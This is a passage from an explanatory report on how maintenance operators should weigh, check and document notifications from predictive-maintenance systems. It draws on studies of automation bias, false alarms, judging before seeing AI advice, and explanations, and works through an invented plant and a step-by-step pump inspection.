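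Newer studies are more favourable to human judgement. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a larger experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. Its web appendix lists 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants adjusted the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out orders, and this time they raised profit by 4.92 percent on average compared with automation alone. This may use their knowledge better than letting them replace the final decision, as in 2020, but the two experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove it.

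Lending provides another favourable case. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, summarises a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications together. The combination did better than either alone in all four arrangements tested. The gain was larger when evaluators looked for contradictions in the algorithm's output and used them as grounds for overruling it. An operator could do something similar with a notification that reports a blocked pump while the flow reading is normal.

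Recent results from other fields are more mixed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports what it calls suggestive evidence that college advisers working with an algorithm improved students' results by using their own judgement. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 business forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it less accurate, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the reduction was large. Maintenance operators might likewise be good at bringing work forward but bad at postponing it, which a plant could find out only from its own record of overruled notifications.

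### When the operator knows something the system does not

The usual reply to the unfavourable results is that people add value when they have information the algorithm lacks, and the favourable cases fit this well. In the 2025 spare-parts experiment, the merchants helped most with products that had little sales history, high margins or large suppliers. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis on salespeople, found that a model usually set more profitable prices, but human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. In both cases, people did well where the algorithm had few past examples to learn from.

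Most of the bail judges presumably had some extra information, so having it is not enough. The more successful judges used it better, and according to Angelova and colleagues they were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, discusses a result of this kind from 62 judges and treats it as suggestive evidence that the better ones pick out the relevant signals. A maintenance operator faces the same temptation to overreact after a spectacular breakdown, when every notification from a similar machine looks urgent for a few weeks.

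Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people average their own estimate with the algorithm's in roughly constant proportions, whether or not they have extra information. Suppose a system estimates that a pump has 40 days left and the operator's guess is 80. An operator who always weights the two equally says 60. That is too close to the system's figure if the operator knows that the pump will stand idle for the next six weeks, and too far from it if the operator merely has a feeling about the pump.

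In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions, and their habit of averaging raised their error by 20 to 61 percent. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25 percent, even though the algorithm remained a black box. Encouraging participants in a further experiment to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut the error by 34 percent.

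*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, instead of asking them for a separate forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking for the adjustment works better because people's judgments contain random error. For the pump, the operator would report the six idle weeks and estimate how much they change the bearing's remaining life, rather than estimate the whole remaining life.

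A notification is often worth questioning when the operator has information the model lacks about how the plant is using the machine. An operator may know that production switched to a thicker liquid this morning, that a fitter moved the sensor yesterday, or that the line will close next week. Notifications are also worth questioning on a newly installed machine whose normal behaviour the model has not yet learned. When practitioners in the trial of IBM's Condition Insight overruled it, they mostly did so for reasons of this kind, which are the right ones even if some of the decisions were wrong.

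The condition fails when the operator is looking only at the vibration curve that the model also uses. It also fails, less obviously, when the operator's additional information is already one of the model's inputs. If the load on a pump is an input, the notification may already account for this morning's increase, and an operator who discounts the notification because of the load counts the same fact twice. Operators can avoid this only if they know which measurements the system uses, which is a good practical reason to print the list beside the notification.

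A fresh inspection gives the operator information the system lacks, even if the operator had none before. It is most useful when its errors have different causes from the system's, since rereading the same faulty sensor only repeats the error. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone, because their errors differed and cancelled out. Those groups combined complete diagnoses, with nobody overruling anyone else, but the same reasoning applies to inspections.

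Even when operators know something relevant that the system doesn't, this seldom justifies skipping the check. Suppose that in the invented plant, 40 percent of false alarms follow a change in load that the system cannot see, but only 10 percent of correct notifications do. On average, 19.8 false alarms and 0.9 correct notifications then follow such a change. An operator who knows that the load has just changed can therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a fault from 15 to about 4 percent.

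That is enough to rule out an immediate repair. Doing nothing would now cost about 4,300 euros on average, slightly less than the repair. But checking first would cost only about 900, so the operator should still check, despite being 96 percent sure that nothing is wrong. To justify closing the notification unchecked, the operator would need evidence that is about 33 times as common with false alarms as with real faults. A change in load is much weaker evidence than that, but seeing a colleague knock the sensor loose just before the notification arrived might be enough.

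## Why operators stop checking or stop responding

A plant can calculate which notifications deserve a check, but operators who work with a system for months tend to depart from that guidance in one of two ways. Some come to accept whatever the system reports and stop looking at the machine, while others come to expect false alarms and respond late or not at all. In their 1997 survey of automation research, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". A remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, a plant that lowers its alarm limits so that operators need not look for missed faults also sends them more false alarms.

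### How checking stops

Operators who accept a system's output too readily tend to make two kinds of error, a tendency researchers call automation bias. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not report it. For example, an operator may pass a pump twice a shift without noticing that it has grown noisier, because no notification came. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as one to replace a coolant tube that is not faulty.

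People may not know that they trust notifications without checking them. In one aviation study, pilots received a false notification that called for shutting down an engine, and all of them shut it down. In interviews, they insisted that they would not shut down an engine because of such a notification and would reduce its power to idle instead. Plant operators who are asked whether they check notifications may also sincerely give the wrong answer.

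Complacency usually develops when the system is reliable and the operator has other work to do. If 95 percent of a system's notifications are right, 19 out of 20 inspections only confirm what the screen already showed. An operator who also has to supply the line with parts and help colleagues shortens the inspections and later skips them. Skipping one saves half an hour immediately, while bad consequences are rare and may come weeks later. Researchers call the result "learned carelessness".

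Up to this point the operator may be behaving sensibly. In the invented plant, checking costs more than it saves once more than 46 percent of notifications are right, so an operator whose system is right 95 percent of the time should skip the check. Skipping it becomes a mistake if a change of coolant or supplier lowers that figure to 30 percent. Each unchecked repair then costs about 1,600 euros more than checking first would. Because the operator no longer inspects anything, he or she will learn of the change only if the repair crew reports that it keeps removing sound parts.

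This may be why experiments have found much less complacency when an automated system's reliability varies over time than when it stays constant. The finding suggests that operators are most likely to stop checking during long periods without visible errors.

### Experts and teams

Neither experience nor a second person checking reliably protects against complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found both problems in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals.

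Studies of pilots and air-traffic controllers show this pattern. In a 1998 comparison, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced controllers used a device that identified conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they did the work by hand. Another study found that a second crew member in the cockpit made no difference to automation bias. People tend to make less effort when they share a task with a colleague or a machine. A second signature on a work order may therefore add little if both people sign after looking at the same screen.

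Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. On this view, experts and novices are both vulnerable because they cannot look at two things at once and look less often at whatever seems not to need attention. The review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training might still reduce it, and experiments in Berlin have tested this by exposing trainees to a system's errors.

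The size of the problem varies too much between aviation studies for a plant to rely on a figure from one of them. One study recorded omission errors in 55 percent of cases and no commission errors, while two others found that commission errors were more common. The studies differed in their tasks and in how much effort it took to see that the automation was wrong.

### Compliance and reliance

An operator can trust a system's notifications without trusting that all is well when there are none, or the reverse. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer proposed distinguishing compliance, which is acting on a notification, from reliance, which is refraining from action as long as there is none. An operator complies by going to the pump when the system reports it, and relies on the system by leaving the other 900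 machines alone.

In theory, compliance should depend on how often notifications are correct, and reliance on how often silence means there is no fault. In the invented plant, most notifications are false alarms but silence almost always means there is no fault, so a rational operator would check each notification and otherwise leave the machines alone.

False alarms and misses should therefore affect operators differently. False alarms make operators trust alerts less, so they respond more slowly or ignore them, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. After misses, operators are less confident that no alert means no fault, so they watch the raw data themselves and have less attention for other work.

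The behaviour of Meyer's participants did not closely match the theory. Students looked for a visual signal with the help of an on/off indicator whose validity Meyer varied. They partly adjusted to its validity, but kept responding to it throughout the experiment even when it was worthless. They found it particularly hard to ignore when it was integrated with the information they were judging. A supplier that prints a red flag on the vibration curve may create the same difficulty, because the operator can't easily read the curve without seeing the flag.

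### An experiment on false alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two kinds of error have separate effects. They paid 32 students to keep a drifting target under control with a joystick while watching a gauge. The students had to press a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read so that checking it took effort.

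After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group worked unaided. The other three had an aid that said "one" when it detected a failure. The aid was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Group | Correct notifications | False alarms | Misses | Response time when the aid reported a real failure | Detection score |
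|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | 0.91 s (equivalent trials) | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

A higher detection score means that people were better at distinguishing failures from normal readings. Students whose aid produced false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real failure as those with a perfect aid. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students whose aid missed failures responded to the few notifications they received as fast as anyone.

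The aid that produced false alarms never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to look at the gauge while it was silent. Surprisingly, their tracking error on the joystick task was still high. Dixon and colleagues measured it in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or notification, and it averaged 243, compared with 131 or less in the unaided and perfect-aid groups. False alarms had evidently damaged reliance as well as compliance, because the students were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. The group whose aid missed failures averaged 182, though the difference between the two groups with faulty aids was not statistically significant.

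One explanation the researchers offer is that false alarms are more conspicuous than misses. Users discover a false alarm as soon as they look at the gauge, but may not discover a miss until the trial ends. They may then conclude that the aid is bad without working out which kind of error it makes. In the invented plant, that conclusion would lead operators to inspect silent machines, which costs far more than it saves.

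Later work found further overlap between reliance and compliance, but the two remain distinct. In another experiment, with aids that were 55 to 100 percent reliable, each kind of error mainly affected the response that theory predicted but also had a smaller effect on the other. Researchers including Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*) have continued to test how separate the two responses are.

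In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students in the false-alarm group still responded to 93 percent of the correct notifications, so they were not ignoring notifications wholesale. They seem to have been slow because they checked the gauge first, which is what plant managers would want from someone whose aid is often wrong. But they checked poorly and accepted about a third of the false alarms.

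Both problems could be worse in a plant than in the laboratory. The students could check by moving their eyes, but an operator may have to cross a hall and open a guard, so ignoring a notification saves far more effort. The screen also showed the students after every trial whether they had been right. In a plant, a missed fault may stay hidden for months until the machine breaks down, and until then nothing discourages operators from relying on the absence of notifications.

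### A queue of notifications

The operators at the chassis plant delayed and selected notifications by pooling them and taking the urgent ones first. This is milder than ignoring the system, but a notification near the bottom of the list can still go unanswered. Herrmann reports that false alarms put the operators' trust in the system at risk. The operators also had to document everything they did, on top of running the plant.

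Herrmann and Nierhoff planned for operators to pool notifications in the new workflow and move repairs to breaks or weekends. They expected this to reduce the stress of rushed repairs. Pooling works if the notifications come early enough and somebody eventually deals with all of them.

Suppose operators in the invented plant have time to inspect only 40 of the 58.5 notifications. If they choose at random, the 18.5 they don't inspect will contain nearly three real faults on average. At 100,000 euros each, these would cost the plant about 285,000 euros. Ranking the notifications reduces this loss only if operators know something that helps them tell real faults from false alarms. If they rank by the urgency shown on the notification, a fault that the system underrates will always go to the bottom of the list.

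Ignoring a notification of a real fault has the same effect as not detecting it. The invented system detects 90 percent of faults, but if operators respond to only half of its notifications, without knowing which are right, the plant acts on only 45 percent of faults. If the plant raised the limit so that the system detected 80 percent of faults but sent few enough false alarms for operators to respond every time, the plant would act on the full 80 percent. In a supplier's test of the software alone, the original setting would look better because it detects more faults.

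### Refusing the system's advice

Research on predictive maintenance has paid more attention to refusal than to complacency. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, begin with the repeated finding that decision-makers often refuse to adopt a system's advice in their work. They reviewed research from fields that had studied acceptance more closely, drew up ten propositions about how people make maintenance decisions, and asked six experts from universities and industry how relevant each one was. From this they identified four conditions that help people accept such a system.

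The decision-maker first needs to trust both the model and the people who built it. An operator may find a limit easier to believe after meeting the engineer who set it. The decision-maker also needs some control over the decision, and enough time and attention to take in the advice. Finally, the organisation has to give decisions to people who can judge them. A notification about a worn bearing does little good if it goes to a planner who cannot judge it, while the technician who can has no say.

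In *Behavioral Maintenance Management*, Van Oudenhoven describes the project's plans to develop these ideas. The researchers chose two companies, one private and one public, for interviews about why people accept or reject such systems. Only planners decide when maintenance takes place at the private company, but technicians can also decide at the public one. The researchers also planned experiments that vary how much control people have and how the system words its advice. Van Oudenhoven completed a doctoral thesis on the subject, *Human-Centric Predictive Maintenance*, in 2025.

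The four conditions are plausible, but six experts can confirm only that they are relevant, not that meeting them changes what operators do. Frequent refusal also does not show that plants suffer more from refusal than from complacency. Refusal is easy to see because the manager who bought the system notices that nobody uses it, whereas an operator who approves every recommendation without checking looks like a satisfied user. A survey that counted acceptance as success would record commission errors as progress. The project's stated aim is broader, covering the quality of decisions as well as their number.

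A shortage of attention can lead operators to stop responding to alerts, but it also produces complacency, in which they stop checking whether the system is right. Which way a busy operator goes may depend on which response takes less effort. If closing a notification takes one click and arranging a repair takes a page of forms, the operator will probably close the notification. If the software has already drafted the work order and approval takes one click, the same operator will probably approve it.

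Herrmann describes a plan of the second kind. Some interviewees expected nearly every notification to be right. Software could then propose the repair, schedule it, assign staff and order parts, while a supervisor approved each step for many machines. Herrmann warns that such monotonous work can lead to "routine-based overtrust". The plant operators he interviewed doubted that the supervisor would know the machines well enough. These concerns are forecasts, because the plant was only considering the plan, whereas the operators had already experienced the burden of false alarms.

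### Too much acceptance or too little

On the invented plant's figures, ignoring notifications is the more expensive mistake. With the original system, it costs about three times as much as repairing without checking, mainly because a breakdown costs much more than a planned repair. If a breakdown cost only 10,000 euros, repairing without checking would cost about 3,700 euros more than checking first, while ignoring the notification would cost only about 230 euros more. A plant should therefore worry most about ignored notifications on its critical machines, and about needless repairs on machines whose breakdowns are cheap.

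Which problem is more likely also depends on the system's age. A new system with badly set limits sends many false alarms, so neglect is more likely. Trust falls after an automation failure and recovers slowly, so operators may go on ignoring notifications for some time after the developers have corrected the limits. Complacency becomes more likely once the system has worked well for a long time, and the plant may then have to persuade operators to keep checking.

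Operators can stop checking and stop responding at the same time, because they form a separate habit for each function of a predictive maintenance system. For example, a plant's coolant-pressure rule might produce several false alarms a week, so operators learn to close its notifications unread (low compliance). The same operators might stop listening to the pumps on their rounds because the vibration monitor covers them (too much reliance). A planner might also copy the system's remaining-life estimates into the calendar without asking what load they assume (unquestioning acceptance).

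A campaign for more trust would help with the coolant rule, provided somebody had first corrected its limit, but would make the other two habits worse, and a campaign for more scepticism would have the opposite effects. The plant also couldn't detect the problem from the overall share of notifications that operators overrule, because it would combine too many refusals in one place with too few in another and leave out the silent pumps.

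## How an operator checks a notification

An operator checking a particular pump needs more specific guidance than advice on how much to trust the system. A check is a series of questions, and the answer to any of them may show that the notification is wrong, or that it is right for an unexpected reason. Starting with the quick questions saves time, because finding a loose sensor, for example, takes a minute and makes the rest of the check unnecessary.

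### One notification, step by step

Suppose a pump in the invented plant normally turns 1,500 times a minute and vibrates at about 2.6 millimetres per second. The system sends a notification that the vibration has reached 4.2, with bearing damage as the suspected fault and a new bearing as the recommended repair. The operator first checks for smoke, grinding noise or a leak, since any of these would be a reason to stop the pump at once and investigate afterwards.

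The operator then checks whether the sensor is faulty. A knocked sensor or a broken cable usually produces a sudden jump, a gap or a flat line, but this curve has climbed steadily for eleven days. The reading also dropped almost to zero on Sunday, when the pump was off but the machine next to it was running, so the sensor is not picking up that machine's vibration. At the pump, the operator finds the sensor firmly attached.

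The operator next takes an independent measurement with a hand-held meter on the same housing. It reads 4.1, which confirms the sensor's reading but not the diagnosis, because both instruments measure the same vibration. Temperature is a different kind of evidence, and the housing is at 71 degrees Celsius, up from 58 on last month's round. The housing looks normal, but a cracked ring would not be visible from the outside, so its appearance should barely change the operator's mind.

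A heavier load could raise both the vibration and the temperature, so the operator checks what has changed in production. According to the log, the pump has run 10 percent faster for the past eight days to fill a large order. To test whether this explains the vibration, the operator gets the shift leader's agreement to run the pump at its usual speed for ten minutes. The vibration falls only to 3.7, so the higher speed explains about 0.5 of the 1.6 increase, leaving 1.1 unexplained. The rise also began three days before the speed changed.

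The maintenance database lists the bearing as 14 months old and has no entry for the greasing due six weeks ago. Either nobody greased the bearing or nobody recorded it, so the operator asks the technician who did the round. The technician remembers skipping this pump because scaffolding blocked the way. The database also contains a similar notification from the spring, but it doesn't help the operator because somebody closed it as a false alarm without giving a reason.

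The operator must still consider what else could produce the signal. Different faults tend to show up at different vibration frequencies, so this step may require a vibration analyst. If the bearing has the same geometry as the laboratory bearing that turned 2,000 times a minute, about 7.1 rollers pass a damaged spot on each turn. At 25 turns a second, the frequency to look for is about 177 a second. At the higher speed, it is about 195. An analyst who looked for 177 in last week's recording would find nothing there and might wrongly reject the notification.

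| Possible cause | What it usually produces | What the operator and analyst find at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced rotor | A peak at once per turn, 25 a second | A small peak, unchanged since the spring |
| Misaligned shaft | Often a peak at twice per turn, 50 a second | No clear peak |
| Vapour bubbles in the liquid | A crackling noise and low inlet pressure | No crackling; normal pressure |
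| Too little grease, no damage | Heat and high-frequency vibration that greasing cures | Greasing helps for an hour, then the vibration returns |
| Damaged bearing ring | A peak at the roller frequency, 177 a second | A clear peak at 177 |

The bearing is probably damaged, and the lack of grease may have caused it. The system's recommendation was right, but a new bearing could fail in the same way if the scaffolding stays where it is.

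Finally, the operator works out how long the decision can wait. At the usual speed, the vibration has risen by 1.1 in eleven days, or 0.1 a day. If the plant shuts pumps down at 5.0, the pump has another 13 days at that rate. That estimate is probably optimistic, because bearings do not wear out at a constant rate. In the laboratory run, clear signs of imminent failure came only in about the last hundred minutes, which a weekly measurement could miss. The operator keeps the pump at its usual speed until the next planned stop on Saturday, four days away, has the system record the vibration every ten minutes, and sets a temporary limit of 4.3. At 0.1 a day the vibration would reach only 4.1 by Saturday, so a reading above 4.3 would mean that the damage is growing faster than expected.

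### Four decisions and a record

In one workflow that Herrmann describes, people start a repair, only prepare it, or reject it as unnecessary, depending on how certain they are that the problem is real. Many notifications call for a fourth decision, to watch the machine for a while.

An immediate repair makes sense when the evidence is strong and the machine may not last until the next planned stop. Preparing a repair suits the pump with the damaged bearing. Herrmann gives a similar example, in which the plant obtains a critical part in advance, stores it close to the machine and fits it during scheduled weekend work. Preparation also costs little if the diagnosis is wrong, because the bearing can go back on the shelf.

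A decision to keep monitoring a machine needs a date, a limit and a named person. The instruction might be "Measure again on Friday at two, or repair if the vibration passes 4.3." Just saying "keep an eye on it" amounts to rejecting the notification without having to justify it. To reject a notification, the operator needs to explain what caused the signal, such as a loose sensor or a change of speed that accounts for the whole rise. Failing to find damage is not enough, especially if the inspection could not have revealed it.

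Herrmann reports that staff at the chassis plant used the operators' documentation to handle later notifications and to improve a machine-learning system. An entry such as "Checked, OK" is useless for either purpose. For the pump, the operator would record the readings at both speeds, the temperature, the missed greasing and the peak at 177, along with the decision, its date and its limit. The record should also list what the operator did not check and who carried out each inspection, since people sometimes skip even required inspections, as happened before one helicopter accident. Herrmann adds that when an operator overrules a notification, the service team must be able to understand why.

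Software can collect part of this record. *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (2022) describes a system that predicts computer faults and emails its predictions to experts every day. The experts see a list of machines ranked by the probability of a malfunction. Beside each probability are the results of decision rules that the developers drew up from experts' knowledge, so an expert can notice when the prediction conflicts with the rules. The experts' decisions go back to the server that trains the model. This saves paperwork, but if the experts wrongly reject a notification and nobody corrects the entry, the model may learn to repeat their mistake.

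### Two workflows

Whether anyone asks these questions depends on where the plant places people in the process. Herrmann compares two arrangements.

In one workflow, software proposes and arranges the repair while a supervisor approves each step. For the pump, the supervisor would see a proposal to fit a new bearing on Saturday, with the part in stock and a crew available. The supervisor could object to the date but would have no evidence about the bearing. The workflow checks whether the repair succeeded, but only after the crew has done the work. In this case the crew would fit the right part, but nobody would learn about the missed greasing. If the cause had been a loose sensor, the crew would have replaced a sound bearing.

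In the other workflow, the sensors and the operator both monitor the machine, and either can raise a suspicion. Someone tests the suspicion by questioning the system and making an additional inspection. The system, the operator or both may propose a solution, and someone checks that it is valid and efficient before work begins. Specialists join if necessary. If the system's proposal falls short, a separate process is used to decide whether the system or the workflow should change. Herrmann associates this workflow with the pump manufacturer.

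The biggest practical advantage of the two-sided workflow is that it can begin without a notification. An operator who hears a pump grinding can ask the system for its recent readings, and if they look normal, the system may have missed a fault. The approval workflow gives the operator no way to raise that observation, because it starts only when the system reports something.

Herrmann prefers the two-sided workflow because it gives people more autonomy and makes better use of their experience, but he does not measure which workflow leads to better maintenance. The two-sided version takes more time, so it won't suit every machine. Under the cost rule for checking, a plant might reasonably let a supervisor approve automatic orders for cheap filters if nearly all their notifications are right, and keep the fuller check for pumps whose breakdown would stop production. Someone would still need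 to compare a sample of the removed filters with the notifications, or nobody would notice if the system got worse.

### Judging before seeing the proposal

An operator who reads "replace the bearing" before looking at the vibration curve is likely to see a damaged bearing in it. Herrmann therefore suggests encouraging employees to work out their own response to a notification before the system shows its solution, and then to compare the two. He compares this use of the system to training with a sparring partner.

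A plant can hide the suspected fault and the recommendation in this way, but it can't hide the notification, so the operator already knows that the system has flagged something as abnormal. In most experiments on the subject, however, participants made their first judgement with no hint from the system.

In the experiment that Herrmann cites, *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results, and could then change their answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start agreed with it 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first.

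Judging first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. For the findings on which experts normally agree, and where the correct answer is therefore most reliable, the results were as follows:

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when radiologists saw the AI's results immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Accuracy when radiologists judged first | 94% | 66% |

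People who judged first did two percentage points worse when the AI was right and four points better when it was wrong. If these differences are accurate, judging first helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. They are too uncertain to use as a rule, since the standard error of the 66 percent figure alone is four points, but they suggest that judging first is most valuable with an unreliable system. In the original invented plant, 85 percent of notifications are false alarms, so an operator who judges first has many errors to catch.

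The radiologists who judged first revised only about 5 percent of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate overall. They were also less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. An operator who decides on "loose sensor" after a glance at the curve could become just as hard to persuade.

Physicians in another experiment made better use of advice that contradicted them. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compared physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, from the start, or not at all. Those without advice were the least accurate, while those who diagnosed first were the most accurate and the best at distinguishing correct from incorrect advice. They also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. The veterinary radiologists saw only flags and confidence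 scores, which may have given them little reason to reconsider. However, the physicians also had to think aloud, which could itself have made them more careful.

Making a judgement before seeing the system's answer helps less when the person has no idea what the answer is. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) showed 34 people distorted photographs and gave them six seconds to choose what each one depicted. The participants then saw the answer of an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, and chose again. Electrodes on their heads measured their mental effort. On photographs that took little effort, the participants and the AI together did better than either alone. On the demanding ones, the odds that participants would resist wrong advice were about a tenth as high, even though they had already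 given their own answer. Writing down a guess is therefore unlikely to provide much protection for an operator who cannot interpret a vibration curve.

An operator's confidence in a first guess is an imperfect guide to whether to keep it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI's. Higher confidence in the first answer was associated with about 40 percent lower odds of adopting the AI's, after controlling for whether each answer was right. The participants were weighing the advice against how sure they felt, which works only to the extent that their confidence matches their accuracy. An operator can reduce this problem by writing down what evidence would disprove the guess, as in "loose sensor, unless the hand-held meter shows the same reading", which makes the guess easier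 to abandon.

Late advice may also have social drawbacks. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 experienced doctors of rehabilitation medicine, argues that it makes contradictions more conspicuous and can threaten the professional identity of senior experts. A plant that displayed each operator's guess next to the system's answer on a public screen would risk this. It could let operators see the comparison privately first.

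Fogliato and colleagues expected judging first to slow the radiologists down substantially, but they found no difference. Those who judged first averaged 189 seconds per X-ray, and the others averaged 191. With so few participants and such large differences in individual speed, the experiment could easily have missed a modest delay. They also mention other techniques for forcing people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's answer, which improved decisions but took longer. In a plant, writing one line before opening the recommendation should take much less time than walking to the pump.

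A guess written down before seeing the recommendation also shows whether an operator who accepts it relied on the system or had already reached the same conclusion independently. Without the guess, nobody can tell. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of measures that count only whether the final decision agrees with the AI's.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

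Many suppliers attach an explanation to each notification, such as a list of the measurements that contributed most to it. An explanation could help an operator accept a correct notification or reject a wrong one, but it could also make a wrong one more convincing. An experiment that tests explanations therefore has to measure operators' responses to correct and wrong notifications separately.

The most encouraging factory result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 images of products for defects such as missing components. All of them also saw an image of a faultless product and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. In half the conditions, they were also shown a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked where the AI located the possible defect. The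 study also tested heatmaps on 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct AI predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong AI predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

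Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on defective and faultless cases. The heatmaps raised it for both professions. The factory workers handled both correct and wrong predictions better with heatmaps, and took about five seconds per image with or without them. The radiologists' accuracy rose because they followed more of the correct predictions, but they also overruled a smaller share of the wrong ones, which overall accuracy alone does not show.

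The difference may lie in how easily people could verify what the heatmap showed. A worker whose attention is drawn to one corner of a circuit board can compare it with the faultless product and see whether a component is missing, but a highlighted patch on an X-ray still requires a difficult judgement. Explanations of pump notifications can also be easy or hard to check. If the explanation is "There is a new peak at 177 a second", an analyst can look for the peak in the recording. If it is "vibration contributed 62 percent of the anomaly score", the operator has nothing to verify at the machine.

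Even the factory workers had an easier check to make than a maintenance operator does. They overruled most wrong predictions without any explanation from the system, but the image contained all the evidence they needed, whereas a maintenance operator at a screen cannot see the bearing.

Experiments on maintenance itself are fewer and less encouraging. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, examined whether showing people more of how a machine-learning aid for maintenance decisions worked helped them recognise when the factors it used, and the weight it gave them, departed from good maintenance practice. Rajabiyazdi also describes a controlled experiment with 24 participants on the same kind of decision. It found no evidence that presenting a reason for the aid's output made people rely on it more appropriately or work more effectively.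 An experiment of that size could miss a moderate benefit, but its result is a reason not to assume there is one.

Other researchers have designed tests to compare the effects of different kinds of information on operators. In *Trust in an Autonomous Agent for Predictive Maintenance*, Simon, Rauffet and colleagues asked participants to accept or reject advice to bring ship maintenance forward or postpone it. The screen showed the system's reliability, the possible consequences of the decision, or both. They predicted that showing reliability would increase acceptance and showing the consequences would reduce it. But accepting more advice is an improvement only if the advice is right. Another design uses a driving simulation in which the vehicle develops a fault. Participants try to identify the fault using a prediction, which comes with a graph, a text, both, or no explanation. Measuring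 how often they find the right fault is more useful to a plant than measuring how often they accept advice.

Results from other studies are mixed. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, heatmaps made no significant difference on either easy or hard photographs. The researchers point out that a heatmap often highlights a sensible part of the picture even when the AI's answer is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, found that explanations and statements of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its correct suggestions and resist its wrong ones, though they still tended to follow some of the wrong ones.

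Checking matters more when a language model writes the explanation, because it can write a fluent one for any notification. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a review of 63 articles from 2019 to early 2025, finds that little research has tested generative AI in systems that explain maintenance predictions to people, and identifies this as a key gap. Most experiments on reliance have used models that choose a label, such as "defective". A written explanation can contain many claims, some of which may be right even if the conclusion is wrong. An operator who confirms that a pump's bearing was last changed 14 months ago may then trust the whole explanation, although the bearing's age is weak evidence of whether it is damaged now.

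Until there is better evidence, a plant could treat a fluent explanation as a list of claims to test. Each claim should cite a particular reading or work order, and the operator should test the claim the conclusion most depends on. For the pump, that is the peak at 177. A second paragraph from the same model does not independently confirm a claim.

Several studies suggest asking the software for something other than a justification. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved decisions about diabetes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, these improved participants' own decision-making skills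 more than explanations that only defended the AI's choice. A notification in this style might explain why the system identifies the bearing as the likely cause rather than the change of speed, which an operator would probably think of first.

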